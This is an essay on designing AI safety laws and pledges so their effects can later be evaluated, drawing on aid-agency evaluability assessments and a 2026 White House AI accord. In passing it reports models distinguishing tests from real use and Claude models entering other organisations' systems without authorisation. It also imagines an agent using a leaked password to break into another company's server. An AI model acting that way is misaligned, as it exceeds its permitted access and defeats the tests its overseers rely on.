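# Making AI safety policies evaluable before they are implemented

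## What it means for a policy to be evaluable

Policy evaluation means finding out whether a law, programme or institution had its intended effects. Governments evaluate job training schemes, vaccination campaigns and foreign aid this way, and there is a professional literature on how to do it. A policy is evaluable if someone could later evaluate it and reach an answer that others have reason to trust. Many policies are not evaluable, often because of choices officials made before the policy started: how they worded its aims, what they measured beforehand, whether they left anyone outside the scheme for comparison, and who would get the data.

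Governments and companies have adopted several kinds of measures to address the risks of advanced AI. A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and under adjusted rules. A code of practice is a set of commitments that firms sign, sometimes to show that they comply with a law; the European Union has one for general-purpose AI. Frontier transparency laws, such as California's 2025 law, require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

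Many of these measures are new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that AI risk management was still largely voluntary and that only a few regulatory regimes had begun to make parts of it legally required. Legislators can therefore still write many of the rules so that people can check them.

### Two meanings of "evaluation"

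People who work on AI usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model rather than an assessment of a policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes model evaluations as processes and tests that measure how a model performs on a particular task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is referring to such tests when it advises evaluators to give uncertainty estimates and mirror real-world use. To avoid confusion, it helps to call this practice "model testing" (developers say "evals") and reserve "evaluation" for policies.

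Even a good test of AI models can fail to show whether the policy requiring it reduces harm. Suppose a law requires developers to test every new model before release for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and every model passes for two years. The law may have led developers to add safeguards, or they may have been about to add them anyway. Developers may also have learned to build models that pass the test but still provide this help in use, or people who would misuse a new model may have switched to an older one that anyone can download. The test results would be the same in each case, but the amount of harm could differ greatly.

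The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Better tests would narrow the gap, but they would not show a legislator what would have happened without the law.

Some recent work uses the word in another way, for scoring policies as written. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) sets out structured criteria for comparing hundreds of AI policies and displaying the trade-offs among them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national rules on criteria that include "measurability", meaning whether anyone can track their implementation. Scores like these can reveal that a draft is vague or has gaps. But tracking implementation is a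 modest requirement, as a case from outside AI shows.

### The vocabulary, from a smoke alarm scheme

In the late 1990s, a public programme in two inner London boroughs gave away smoke alarms to reduce injuries from house fires. DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002) reported the results in *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*. They paired 40 deprived electoral wards by level of deprivation, and an independent statistician randomly chose which ward in each pair would get the alarms.

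Outputs are what a policy directly produces. The programme's outputs were the 20,050 alarms it gave to 19,950 households, along with fittings and fire safety brochures, and free installation for the 1,640 households that accepted it. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), the standard reference on these terms, notes that outputs are within the control of the team running a programme. Because the team controls them, outputs are easy to count and can easily be mistaken for evidence that the programme succeeded.

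An outcome is a change in behaviour or conditions that follows from the outputs. For the alarms to do any good, people had to install them and keep them working. Between 12 and 18 months later, a researcher who did not know which wards had received alarms visited a random sample of council homes and tested any alarms there. In the wards with the giveaway, 16 percent of the homes had a working alarm, compared with 17 percent in the wards without it.

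Impact is the final change the policy is meant to produce, here fewer injuries. The trial found no reduction in injuries. Over two years the injury rate in the alarm wards was 1.3 times the rate in the other wards, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9, which is consistent with a modest benefit at most. Because DiGuiseppi and colleagues had looked at working alarms as well as injuries, they could also explain the failure. Few people had installed or maintained the alarms.

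Two further terms describe what the results are compared with. A baseline is the value of an indicator before the policy, or the expectation of it, changes behaviour. The researchers had fire and injury records for the 13 months before the giveaway. Serious injuries in the alarm wards fell by 13 percent from that baseline, which makes the scheme look mildly successful. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe it, so the researchers estimated it from the wards that got no alarms, where serious injuries fell by 50 percent. Serious injuries were rare enough that chance could explain the gap, so the trial gives no reason to think that alarms hurt people. But because injuries fell further in the wards without alarms, there are no grounds for crediting the alarms with the 13 percent fall.

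The London programme copied an earlier one in Oklahoma City, where serious fire injuries fell by 80 percent in the area with free alarms and rose by 8 percent in the rest of the city. DiGuiseppi and colleagues suspect that part of the fall was regression to the mean, the tendency of places with unusually bad figures to move back towards the average regardless of any intervention. They also think that residents of the two cities may have differed in how likely they were to install the alarms.

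Reports on such schemes still mix counts with estimates. *Burn Prevention in the Home* (Lord, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a campaign the American Red Cross began in 2014 has installed 3,155,254 smoke alarms and saved 2,479 lives. Volunteers can count the alarms, which are an output, as they install them, but the number of lives saved depends on a counterfactual judgement about how many of those people would have died without an alarm.

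The terms carry over to the imagined law on testing models for help with biological weapons:

| Term | What it could be for that law |
|---|---|
| Output | Tests completed, reports filed |
| Outcome | Developers fix a dangerous flaw, or hold back a release, because of a test |
| Impact | Less misuse, or a lower probability of a severe case |
| Baseline | How often developers found and fixed such flaws before they expected a law |
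| Counterfactual | What the same developers would have tested and fixed without it |

### Evaluable in principle, in practice, and to some purpose

OECD/IsDB define evaluability as the degree to which an intervention "can be evaluated in a reliable and credible fashion". Their term "intervention" covers strategies and institutions as well as projects, so it includes a safety institute. According to their glossary, an evaluation's credibility depends partly on its independence from the people who designed and ran the policy. Outsiders could therefore have little reason to accept a company's own account of how well its safety commitments worked, even if that account were entirely accurate.

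A brief by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development adopts a stricter definition, which it calls narrow but useful. Under this definition, a project is evaluable to the extent that others can verify its value or its expected results. This may be too narrow for AI safety. If the expected result was that every developer would file its report on time, a regulator could verify that they had without learning anything about risk.

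*Planning Evaluability Assessments*, Rick Davies's 2013 literature review for DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, distinguishes two senses of "evaluable" and adds a third consideration that most practitioners also look at. One sense is evaluability in principle, which depends on the policy's design. A reader must be able to tell what the policy is supposed to change and by what steps. A law that requires model testing but doesn't say what should happen after a bad result has a gap in its design, so an evaluator would have to guess which effects to look for.

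In practice, whether a policy can be evaluated depends on whether the relevant data exists, whether anyone has the systems to produce it, and whether an evaluator can obtain it at a tolerable cost. Even a well-designed law can fail to meet these conditions. If developers don't share their test results and their records of what they changed afterwards, an evaluator can't obtain that data even when the law makes clear what data is needed.

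The last consideration is whether an evaluation would be useful. *When to evaluate*, 2018 British government guidance for public health workers, suggests asking whether policy decisions could rely on the results, whether there is already enough evidence, and whether it is too early for a study to mean anything. Evaluators at the World Bank recommend checking evaluability partly as a remedy for "evaluitis", in which evaluation becomes a ritual. For an AI law, the practical test might be whether legislators must decide on a set date to keep, change or drop it, because even a sound study loses most of its value if it arrives after that decision.

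Evaluability is a matter of degree, and a low score does not rule out evaluation. Because evaluation methods vary so much, Davies advises treating a low score as a measure of difficulty that managers and evaluators then respond to. OECD/IsDB add that for complex interventions, or where uncertainty is high, the right response may be a different kind of study, such as one that gives staff findings while they work. That may suit a new safety institute better than a single evaluation after five years.

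### Why the time before implementation matters

Aid agencies learned from failed evaluations that an evaluability assessment, a short study of whether and how a policy can be evaluated, has to come early to catch faults in the policy's design. DFID's review cites a Dutch evaluator, Ruben, who judged in 2012 that two thirds of the evaluations of private sector aid programmes were unusable. The reasons included vague objectives, missing indicators, missing baseline data and a theory of the programme too general to test. Davies traces at least five of the problems on Ruben's list to the design stage. Davies also quotes EBRD staff, who observed that a check just before the final evaluation may save wasted effort, but by then "it is too late to do anything to change the reality".

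Baselines are the clearest case, though some can be reconstructed later. The London injury figures came from records that hospitals, the coroner and the fire brigade kept anyway, so a researcher could probably have assembled much of that baseline years afterwards. But no register recorded the share of homes with an alarm, so somebody had to measure it at the time. Much of the information that matters in AI safety also has to be collected at the time. For example, how long a developer tested a model before release, and what it fixed as a result, may never enter any public record.

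A baseline is harder to choose when companies may have acted in anticipation of a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If a law made those safeguards compulsory a year later, a baseline from the day it took effect would miss the law's influence on developers who had acted because they saw it coming. An earlier baseline would wrongly attribute the safeguards to the law if the developers had adopted them for other reasons. To tell which happened, an evaluator needs evidence from the period about why the companies acted, since people's later memories of their own motives are a weak substitute.

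Comparison groups disappear more abruptly. London had one because the programme left out half the wards. If the boroughs had offered alarms in all 40 wards in the same months, later analysis would have had no untreated wards to compare them with, and the 13 percent fall might well have been recorded as a success. A law that binds every developer from the same date also removes the comparison group, unless its drafters plan for another.

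Vague aims make it hard to judge whether a policy has worked. DiGuiseppi and colleagues measured success by fire injuries that led to an emergency department visit, a hospital stay or a death. If the programme's only stated aim had been to promote fire safety, its organisers could have claimed success by pointing to 20,050 alarms and brochures in several languages, and nobody could have shown they were wrong. The sponsors of an act to "promote trustworthy AI" could claim success just as easily. Such vagueness is not always careless. Davies notes that political needs can override technical concerns about a design, and that where many partners share the decisions, they may have to discover their objectives through discussion. A loose phrase may be the only one that a parliament could agree on, even though it makes the law harder to judge later.

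### What AI safety adds

AI safety policies are harder to evaluate than a smoke alarm scheme. The worst harms are severe but rare, so several years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a policy prevented one. Few companies work at the frontier (12 published or updated safety frameworks for it in 2025), too few for a lottery like the one London held among its wards. Models change so fast that an indicator chosen for this year's systems may miss what matters in next year's. Developers also hold much of the evidence and have commercial reasons not to share it.

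## Checking a proposal with an evaluability assessment

A careful reading of a proposal reveals some of these difficulties while officials can still change it. An evaluability assessment makes that reading systematic. Assessors study the policy's documents and talk to the people who will run it and to those who want to know whether it works. They then report whether an evaluation is feasible and what should change beforehand, but do not judge whether the policy is succeeding.

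### Where the method came from

Joseph Wholey and colleagues developed evaluability assessment in the 1970s at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. US agencies had paid for many evaluations of social programmes, and a good number found no effect or a negative one. Often the problem was the programme itself. According to a summary of Wholey's findings relayed in Davies's 2013 review for DFID, some programmes had never fully started and others did not exist. Many goals existed only on paper, or the people involved disagreed about them. Results went unread because their intended users had never agreed with the study's focus.

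A finding of no effect means little in such cases. Suppose a job training programme never hired its trainers. A study would find that participants earned no more than before, and a legislator might conclude that training doesn't work. To prevent this, Wholey proposed checking, before anyone paid for the study, that the programme really existed, that its aims were agreed, and that its activities could logically lead to those aims.

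The early American assessments took from two weeks to a year. Debra Rog reviewed how agencies had used them and found that most suggested improvements to a programme's management, performance measures or evaluation plan, but that an evaluation seldom followed. It is unclear whether this counts in the method's favour, because the assessments may have saved money on hopeless studies, or agencies may have commissioned them to put off evaluations they did not want.

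Aid agencies later adopted the method. Davies found 133 documents on it from 1979 to 2012, and international development agencies had produced 44 percent of them. Most assessments covered a single project, but some covered country strategies, partnerships and legislation, including a 1970s US law on careers education, so assessing a law on AI would not be unusual.

### The steps

Davies compared a dozen published versions of the process, which had most steps in common, and found no reason to recommend any one over the others. Peter Craig's briefing for the research body What Works Scotland, *Evaluability Assessment* (2018), describes a similar process that the body and its partners used to plan evaluations of Scottish public services. The imagined law from the previous section, which makes developers test whether new models can help with biological weapons, can illustrate the steps.

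Assessors first decide which period, places and organisations the assessment will cover, and agree with whoever commissioned it on what they will deliver. For the imagined law, they would have to decide whether "the policy" includes only developers' tests or also the regulator's checks on those tests.

They then read the bill, any official estimate of its costs and benefits, guidance, budgets and, if the policy has started, progress reports. They look for an account of how the policy should work and note where the documents contradict each other. For example, the guidance for the imagined law might say the tests are meant to stop dangerous releases, while the minister's speech says they are meant to inform the public.

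Documents are often out of date or incomplete, so assessors also talk to the people involved. What Works Scotland recommends including policymakers, the practitioners who will deliver the policy, and often the staff who handle routine data. For the imagined law, that would mean the regulator, the developers' testing teams and probably someone who manages incident records. Assessors ask each of them what the policy is for and what they want to learn from an evaluation. Involving them early also gives them a stake in the result, which was missing from Wholey's unread studies.

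Next, assessors and participants agree on a theory of change, a chart of the steps from the policy's activities to its impact and the assumptions behind each step. In Scotland, researchers typically drafted the chart from the documents and revised it in a workshop. If participants cannot agree on the chart, they have learned something useful about the policy before much money has been spent on it.

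Once they have the chart, assessors can review the evidence and data to find out what earlier studies have settled, which remaining uncertainties matter most, and who holds records on each step. Craig says administrative data are often the key to an affordable evaluation, especially where someone can link records of who was exposed to the policy to records of what happened to them. For the imagined law, an equivalent would be a file for each model showing the test result, the date, and what the developer changed afterwards.

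The assessors then compare several options for evaluating the policy, including not evaluating it. This can be the right choice if any effect would be too small to detect, or would take so long to appear that the study would cost more than it was worth. Craig suggests setting out a range of options even when one seems clearly best, so that readers can see the reasons for the recommendation.

Finally, the assessors recommend changes and take their draft back to the participants. They might propose a clearer aim, a new record or a better date for the evaluation. Davies and Craig think the assessors should not design the evaluation in detail, which is a substantial job of its own.

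Laura Leviton, who has written widely on the method, objects that any list of stages is unrealistic, because in practice a document leads the assessor to a person, who hands over another document. The Scottish team still found it helpful to hold three workshops, one each on the theory of change, the data and the options.

Davies and Craig differ on how far assessors should go in reshaping the policy. Davies says assessors can recommend changes to a project's design, and sees the chance to improve it as a main reason for assessing early. Craig treats the method as a way to plan evaluations, not to develop policies, and warns that without a clear model of the policy, assessors can offer only very general advice. Davies's version seems more useful for an AI bill that legislators are still drafting. But if the drafters have not decided what should happen after a failed test, the assessors can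 point this out but can't make the decision for them.

### Davies's checklist and what its scores mean

Davies combined the questions that various agencies ask into a checklist with three parts. The table condenses it.

| Part | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| Design | Are the final aims clear, and the steps towards them? Do the aims meet a real need? Could these activities plausibly achieve them in the time allowed? Would the indicators capture the intended changes, and would two observers record the same value? Which links in the chain matter most? What outside influences are at work, and how do the policy's own parts interact? Do the documents agree with each other, and do the people involved? |
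| Information | Is the set of documents complete? Is there a baseline? Is there a comparison group? Does someone collect data on every indicator, often enough? Do records show who took part in what? Does the data separate the groups that matter, such as women and men? Can evaluators get hold of earlier reviews? Could existing staff and systems produce whatever is missing? |
| Institutional context | Can evaluators reach the people they need? Are there enough money, time and skills? Could the results still influence a decision? Who wants the evaluation, and what do they want to know? Are there ethical problems? Could those involved cope with bad news? |

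The design questions test whether someone could evaluate a policy's theory. They do not test whether the theory is right, which is the purpose of the evaluation itself. Davies points out that a project's theory can be clear, plausible and measurable but still turn out to be wrong because people did not behave as the project's designers expected.

Many agencies turn such a checklist into a score. The International Labour Organization's tool has 23 questions in six groups, with a different weight for each group. Davies favours adding up the answers because totals let an agency compare projects and see where problems cluster. He also wants the weights stated and, if possible, explained. Without explicit weights, every item counts equally, so a missing progress report would affect the total as much as a missing baseline.

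Some agencies also set a pass mark. The Inter-American Development Bank required a minimum score of 5 before a project could go to its board. A template at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime called for an average above 50 percent before an evaluation could proceed. Davies advises against such thresholds unless there are very good grounds for them. One reason is that requirements differ between evaluation methods. Heidi Monk, who worked on guidance for Canada's International Development Research Centre, argued that some kinds of evaluation can do without baseline data or a theory of how the programme works. Researchers who tried to adapt Wholey's framework for an organisation in West Africa also found no guidance in the literature on how much evidence is enough.

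A pass mark can also hide a fatal flaw. An AI law could score 60 percent for its excellent documents, willing participants and generous budget, even if evaluators had no way to tell what would have happened without it. If the score is instead read as Davies's index of difficulty, a poor score means that the policy's managers must say how they will fill the gaps, or that the firms bidding for the evaluation must explain how their method would cope with them.

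Some gaps matter far more than others. In a study of 28 Swedish-funded projects on democracy and human rights, two of the 13 criteria were enough to pick out 86 percent of the most evaluable projects: whether the outputs were identifiable, and how easily an evaluator could attribute the benefits to the project alone. This pattern was found after the fact in a small sample, but it is a warning for AI safety, where outputs are easy to identify and attribution is very hard.

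### Who should do it, and whether it works

Davies recommends that an independent third party carry out the assessment, rather than the policy's managers or the team that hopes to evaluate it later. A firm that wants the evaluation contract has a reason to play down the difficulties. Davies found one case in which a firm already under contract advised against the planned evaluation of a US-funded microenterprise programme in Brazil, but its large contract also covered several other projects, so it lost little by being frank. Assessors need to know both evaluation methods and the subject. For an AI law, someone on the team must be able to judge whether a proposed test could detect the danger it is meant to find.

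An evaluability assessment is quick and fairly cheap. Davies suggests five days for one based on documents alone and up to two weeks for one with visits. DFID's desk studies cost £4,000 on average in about 2012, and an assessment for UNICEF in Tanzania, with two weeks of fieldwork, cost $14,766. But a study of five country partnerships for the Norwegian aid agency took 24 weeks. Assessing an AI policy that covers several companies with confidential records would probably take more than five days.

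There is little evidence that evaluability assessments lead to improvements. Davies found only one organisation, the Inter-American Development Bank, that had reviewed its own long experience with them. Its evaluation office rated the designs of projects that the bank approved in 2001, 2005 and 2009. The 2005 designs showed some improvement, but the 2009 designs scored worse than the 2001 designs on eight of nine dimensions. The bank had meanwhile doubled the number of projects it approved, so the designs might have been even worse without the assessments, but there was no control group to test this.

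Davies instead justifies the method by its low cost. He reasons that if an assessment costs a tenth as much as the evaluation, it only has to make the evaluation a tenth more valuable to pay for itself. This is true if the evaluation would have been worth at least its price without the assessment. But an evaluation that nobody would have read has no value to increase, so the assessment pays for itself only if it gets the evaluation cancelled or finds it a reader.

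In a more recent example, researchers in Scotland had completed at least fifteen assessments by 2018, on subjects including free school meals, a box of baby supplies for new parents and two parts of the Community Empowerment Act. According to What Works Scotland, several evaluations followed, including studies of a nurse visiting scheme for families and a programme of brief help for people in distress. Other assessments prevented commitments to evaluate programmes that needed more development or had little realistic chance of producing a benefit. This account comes from people who carried out the assessments, and it includes no comparison with evaluations that went ahead without an assessment. It does show that governments will use the method on national policies and will sometimes act on the advice.

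Craig's main warning is that an assessment can become "a form of window dressing", or a way to put off decisions, if the people who commission it have not committed to acting on its recommendations. They do not need to set money aside beforehand, because the assessment may justify a budget or show that no evaluation is worthwhile. He adds that agreement is hard to sustain if participants change midway, especially if senior people join near the end. A government that changes ministers while negotiating with AI companies could easily have this problem.

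The Inter-American Development Bank's evaluation office found that project teams had not supplied the missing pieces they had said they would add after approval. The office warned that even projects with high scores might turn out not to be evaluable if their teams had no incentive to follow up.

### The White House Accord, item by item

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. It is a voluntary pledge of two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

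- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
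- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the fixes happen.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

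An assessor would first have to establish which company's models and staff the pledge covers, because the sources differ. Mascellino reports that Elon Musk signed for xAI, while Stan lists SpaceX among the six. The difference may be a formality.

**Design.** The accord is clearer than many pledges about who checks whom. It also contains two usable outcomes: companies fix the problems they find, and models stay out of systems they should not enter. Its scope is less clear, because the December commitments refer to monitoring models in "critical areas" and, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, nobody has defined these. The accord does address a real need, at least on unintended access. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents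 of their own.

The accord's logic is plausible. An auditor finds a weak control, the board committee hears of it, the company fixes it, and fewer models get out of control. The weak point is the step from the auditor's finding to the fix. The company hires the auditor, and Faisal reports that there are no clear penalties for missing a deadline. An evaluation should probably concentrate on that step, because the others hardly matter if companies ignore what auditors find.

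The December deadlines provide some indicators. Two observers would mostly agree on whether a company had hired an auditor, so that indicator is reliable. But it is a poor measure of safety, because a company can hire an auditor and give it little to examine. "Form an internal team" is an even weaker measure, because a company that already has safety staff could meet the deadline by relabeling some of them as the team.

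Outside influences would make any result harder to interpret. The same companies face California's transparency law and the European code of practice, and recent incidents have also given them reasons to tighten controls. The four layers also start at about the same time, so if incidents fell, an evaluator could not easily tell whether the auditors or the internal teams had caused the drop.

The documents do not fully match. In September the board committee was to oversee the work and make sure problems got fixed, but in December the companies promised to aim for one meeting. The people involved may not share a purpose either. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, but according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Evaluating whether self-policing is enough would require different questions from evaluating which measures are ready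 to become law.

**Information.** The accord, the list of dates and the promised roadmaps are public or should be soon, but most of the evidence that matters is held by the companies. According to Mascellino, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, so an outside evaluator could study them only if the company shared them.

The incidents that companies have already disclosed give a partial but unreliable baseline, since each company decided what to look for and when to tell the public. If the accord leads to better monitoring, the number of known incidents could rise while the true number falls. A better baseline is still possible because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards. An auditor who starts work in early January will have no agreed standard to audit against, but could use that month to record which controls exist and how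 well they work. This would miss some of the accord's early influence, since the companies will have begun to adapt in September, but it would be far better than starting to measure in the summer.

All six companies have the same deadlines, so none can serve as a comparison for the others. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but they may differ from the six in too many ways to be a useful comparison.

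Data on incidents might come from the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force gave Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, the job of building a reporting system for early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Evaluators could use the system if every company reported the same kinds of event. Davies asks about separating data on women from data on men. Similarly, the incident records should distinguish companies, models and types of risk, because one total for the whole industry would hide a single firm's failure.

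**Institutional context.** With only six companies, the number of people to interview is manageable. According to Faisal, the companies are to communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This simplifies contact, but it also means the government receives information through the companies' own association. Audit reports may describe security holes that should stay secret, so evaluators would need confidential access.

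The task force is an obvious user for the results, since it has a working group on the accord, but the timing is difficult. The task force has 120 days from its first official meeting, on 15 October, to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, twelve days after the January deadline. A study that reported by then could show which companies had done what they promised, but not whether the accord had made anything safer.

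The proposal's design is a moderate obstacle to evaluation, and the lack of information is a severe one. Most of what is missing would be easy to add while the companies are still drafting contracts and standards.

| Before | What to add | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | A stated aim, such as fewer cases of unintended access and quicker repairs | Judging the accord by outcomes as well as by appointments |
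| 31 December | Shared definitions of "critical areas", of a reportable incident, and of the staff and powers an internal team needs | Comparing the six companies on the same terms |
| 31 December | In each auditor's contract, a finishing date, a baseline report in January and permission to share findings with an evaluator | A before-and-after comparison by someone outside the company |
| 31 January | One set of minimum standards, or a public list of how the six sets differ | Knowing what the auditors tested the controls against |
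| 31 January | A dated log of each fault, who found it, when the company repaired it and why | Testing whether audits lead to repairs |
| 31 January | A named evaluator, a budget and a later decision that the results should inform | A study of effects that somebody will use |

The finishing date is the most pressing item. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for completing their work, so a company could meet the December commitment and never receive an audit. Even doing everything in the table would not produce a comparison group. An evaluator could say with some confidence whether audits changed what companies did, but could say much less about whether they made the public safer.

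### Tools that score a policy's text

The Harvard Kennedy School's instrument for comparing governance proposals rates policies from their text, as does the August 2026 framework for national AI regulation, which includes measurability among its criteria. An evaluability assessment covers some of the same questions about design, but it also covers questions that the text of a law seldom answers: who holds the data, whether they will share it, and who would use the results.

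A high score on either tool is no evidence that a policy works, because both tools rate its wording, and a rater can do that before the policy takes effect. If the companies and the White House adopted every item in the table above, the accord would immediately deserve a better grade for measurability, and it would keep that grade even if all six companies then ignored their auditors.

Scores might still predict effects. To find out, researchers would have to score many policies in advance, wait for independent evaluations of what each one achieved, and check whether those with higher scores had done better. This would require policies that can be evaluated. The Inter-American Development Bank's experience is a reason to be cautious about even the more modest expectation that a design with a high score will prove evaluable, because the people running a project can neglect its baseline and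 records however well the proposal described them.

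## Setting out how the policy is supposed to work

Davies's checklist starts with a policy's aims and the steps towards them. Assessors can't answer most of the later questions until someone has written those steps down. Evaluators usually do this in a logic model, a chart that runs from a policy's resources and activities to its outputs, outcomes and impact. Adding the assumptions behind each step turns the chart into a theory of change.

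A duty to report incidents is a useful example because it looks simple but depends on many steps. Suppose a law requires frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their models to a public body. The body works out what went wrong and tells other developers how to prevent it. California already has a reporting duty, but this example is a simplified version.

### Drawing the chart

It is safer to start a chart on the right, with the problem, than on the left, with the staff and money the government plans to provide. People often start on the left, but anyone who starts from an activity can usually think of some benefit to attach to it. Here the intended impact is less harm from AI incidents. To achieve it, developers must avoid repeating their own and each other's incidents, which they can only do if they know of a fix that works. Before that, someone must have heard about the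 incident and found its cause. These steps require a legal duty to report incidents, staff who understand AI models and a secure place to keep the reports.

Following a single case forwards is a good way to check the result. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent finds a password that an engineer left in a log file and uses it to enter another company's server. The developer reports this to the public body, whose analysts work with the developer's engineers and establish that the agent could read files it didn't need. The body then notifies the other developers of the fault and recommends that they keep passwords out of logs and limit what agents can read. A year later, an agent at a rival company searches similar files and finds nothing it can use.

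A first draft of the chart might go from reports filed to causes identified, fixes shared, repeat incidents avoided and harm reduced. The imagined case includes two events that this draft misses. The developer had to notice the break-in before it could report it, and the rival had to act on the notice. Drafters can easily overlook both, because neither is something the public body does. The full chain is:

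Resources → guidance and a reporting system → developers notice incidents → reports filed → causes identified → fixes shared → developers adopt the fixes → repeat incidents avoided → harm reduced

The reports and the body's findings and notices are outputs, while adopting a fix and avoiding a repeat are outcomes. Better monitoring by developers is also an outcome, but it comes before the reports, so a chart with all the outputs in one column and all the outcomes in the next would misplace it.

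### Adding the assumptions

Each arrow in the chain is a claim that could be wrong. Drafters can make these claims testable by writing down what each one assumes, what would show the assumption to be false, and who would hold the evidence.

| Arrow | Assumption | What would show it false | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources → guidance and reporting system | The body can hire people who understand the models, and can define a serious incident clearly | Posts stay empty, or developers disagree about whether the same incident counts | The public body and the developers |
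| Guidance → developers notice incidents | Developers monitor their models closely, including those that only their own staff use | Victims or researchers discover incidents before the developer does | Developers, victims and researchers |
| Developers notice → reports filed | Developers would rather report than stay silent | Internal logs or whistleblowers reveal serious incidents that nobody reported | Developers and their staff |
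| Reports → causes identified | Reports contain enough technical detail | Analysts close many cases without finding a cause, or a later incident disproves their diagnosis | The public body and the reporting developer |
| Causes → fixes shared | A fix exists, and the body can describe it without revealing trade secrets or helping attackers | Notices are too vague for engineers to use, or arrive after the incident has recurred elsewhere | The public body and the engineers who receive the notices |
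| Fixes shared → fixes adopted | Other developers have the same weakness and think the fix is worth its cost | Developers read the notice and change nothing | The other developers |
| Fixes adopted → repeats avoided | The fix also works on newer models and on other companies' systems | The same fault causes an incident at a developer that had adopted the fix | Developers, and the public body if they report it |
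| Repeats avoided → harm reduced | The incidents that developers report have the same causes as the most harmful ones | Several severe incidents have causes that appear in no earlier report | Victims, the public body and other authorities |

Officials could test some of these assumptions before the law takes effect. For example, they could send every developer the same ten invented incidents and ask which it would report. If the answers differ widely, the definition needs revising, and later differences between the companies' totals would mean little.

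Developers hold at least some of the evidence for almost every row, and nearly all the evidence on whether they adopt fixes. Drafters of a law can easily miss this because the body that sends the notices will have a complete record of sending them. They could require each developer to answer every notice with one of four replies: it had already fixed the fault, it fixed the fault on a given date, the fault does not affect its systems, or it has decided not to act, for a stated reason. Some answers would be untrue, but an auditor could check a sample.

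Evidence for each arrow also lets evaluators find where a policy failed, as the London researchers did by checking for working smoke alarms. If incidents keep recurring under the reporting duty, officials will need to know whether developers aren't reporting them, analysts aren't finding the causes, or other companies are ignoring the notices, because each problem would need a very different remedy.

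### Where measurement usually stops

In *Thinking Ahead, Looking Back*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2013) describes a similar chain for regulation in general. It starts with the institutions that make a rule and continues through the rule and its enforcement to changes in how companies behave. It ends at the "ultimate outcome of concern", the problem that led legislators to act, such as pollution or fraud.

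Evaluators can study three parts of this chain: how well the regulator has carried out the rule, how closely companies comply with it, and how much the underlying problem has changed. For the reporting duty, the regulator's activity includes issuing guidance, closing cases and sending notices. The relevant company behaviour is monitoring, reporting and adopting fixes. The underlying problem is the harm that AI incidents cause.

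The law requires developers to report incidents but not to act on notices about incidents elsewhere, although most of its benefit depends on developers acting on those notices. An evaluator who checked only compliance could therefore judge the law fully successful even if no developer had adopted a single fix.

Many official figures measure only an even earlier step, the regulator's own activity. The Mercatus Center's *Cultural and Institutional Barriers to Smarter Regulation* argues that Congress learns little or nothing about whether rules achieve their aims when it oversees agencies by looking at how much enforcement they do or how many rules they produce. The center's *How “Expert” Are the Expert Agencies?* complains that many US agencies do not ask what problem a rule should solve, and that those that do often give a cursory answer with no causal theory. Mercatus favours free markets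 and so has a reason to look for faults in regulation, but people who want stricter rules on AI also need to know whether the rules work.

Few studies go further along the chain. Coglianese and Bennear (2005), in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies*, called such research "remarkably scarce" relative to the number of environmental decisions US governments had made. Governments' rulemaking procedures have also received little scrutiny. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) reports that the OECD called on governments to do more to find out which of these procedures advance their policy goals.

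One reason is probably cost. A regulator produces figures on its own activity as it works, but it has to ask companies about their behaviour, and it may have to look for harm among people who have never heard of the regulator. The AI body could say next month that it had received 40 reports and sent 12 notices. It would need visits, technical staff and cooperation from the companies to find out whether anyone had changed a system because of those notices.

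Data on all three parts of the chain would still not prove that the law had worked, because other factors can influence each stage. Coglianese's map shows these influences as arrows. Incidents might fall, for example, because new models follow instructions better or because large customers have started to demand tighter security. The map also has a box for other outcomes of concern. For the reporting duty, one of these might be that engineers spend time on paperwork instead of repairs.

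### Asking for whom, and in what circumstances

The chart so far shows all developers reacting alike. A company with a large safety team and a company that has just lost its security chief may respond very differently to the same duty. Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley addressed this problem in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. Their approach, now usually called realist evaluation, investigates what works for whom, in what circumstances and through what mechanism.

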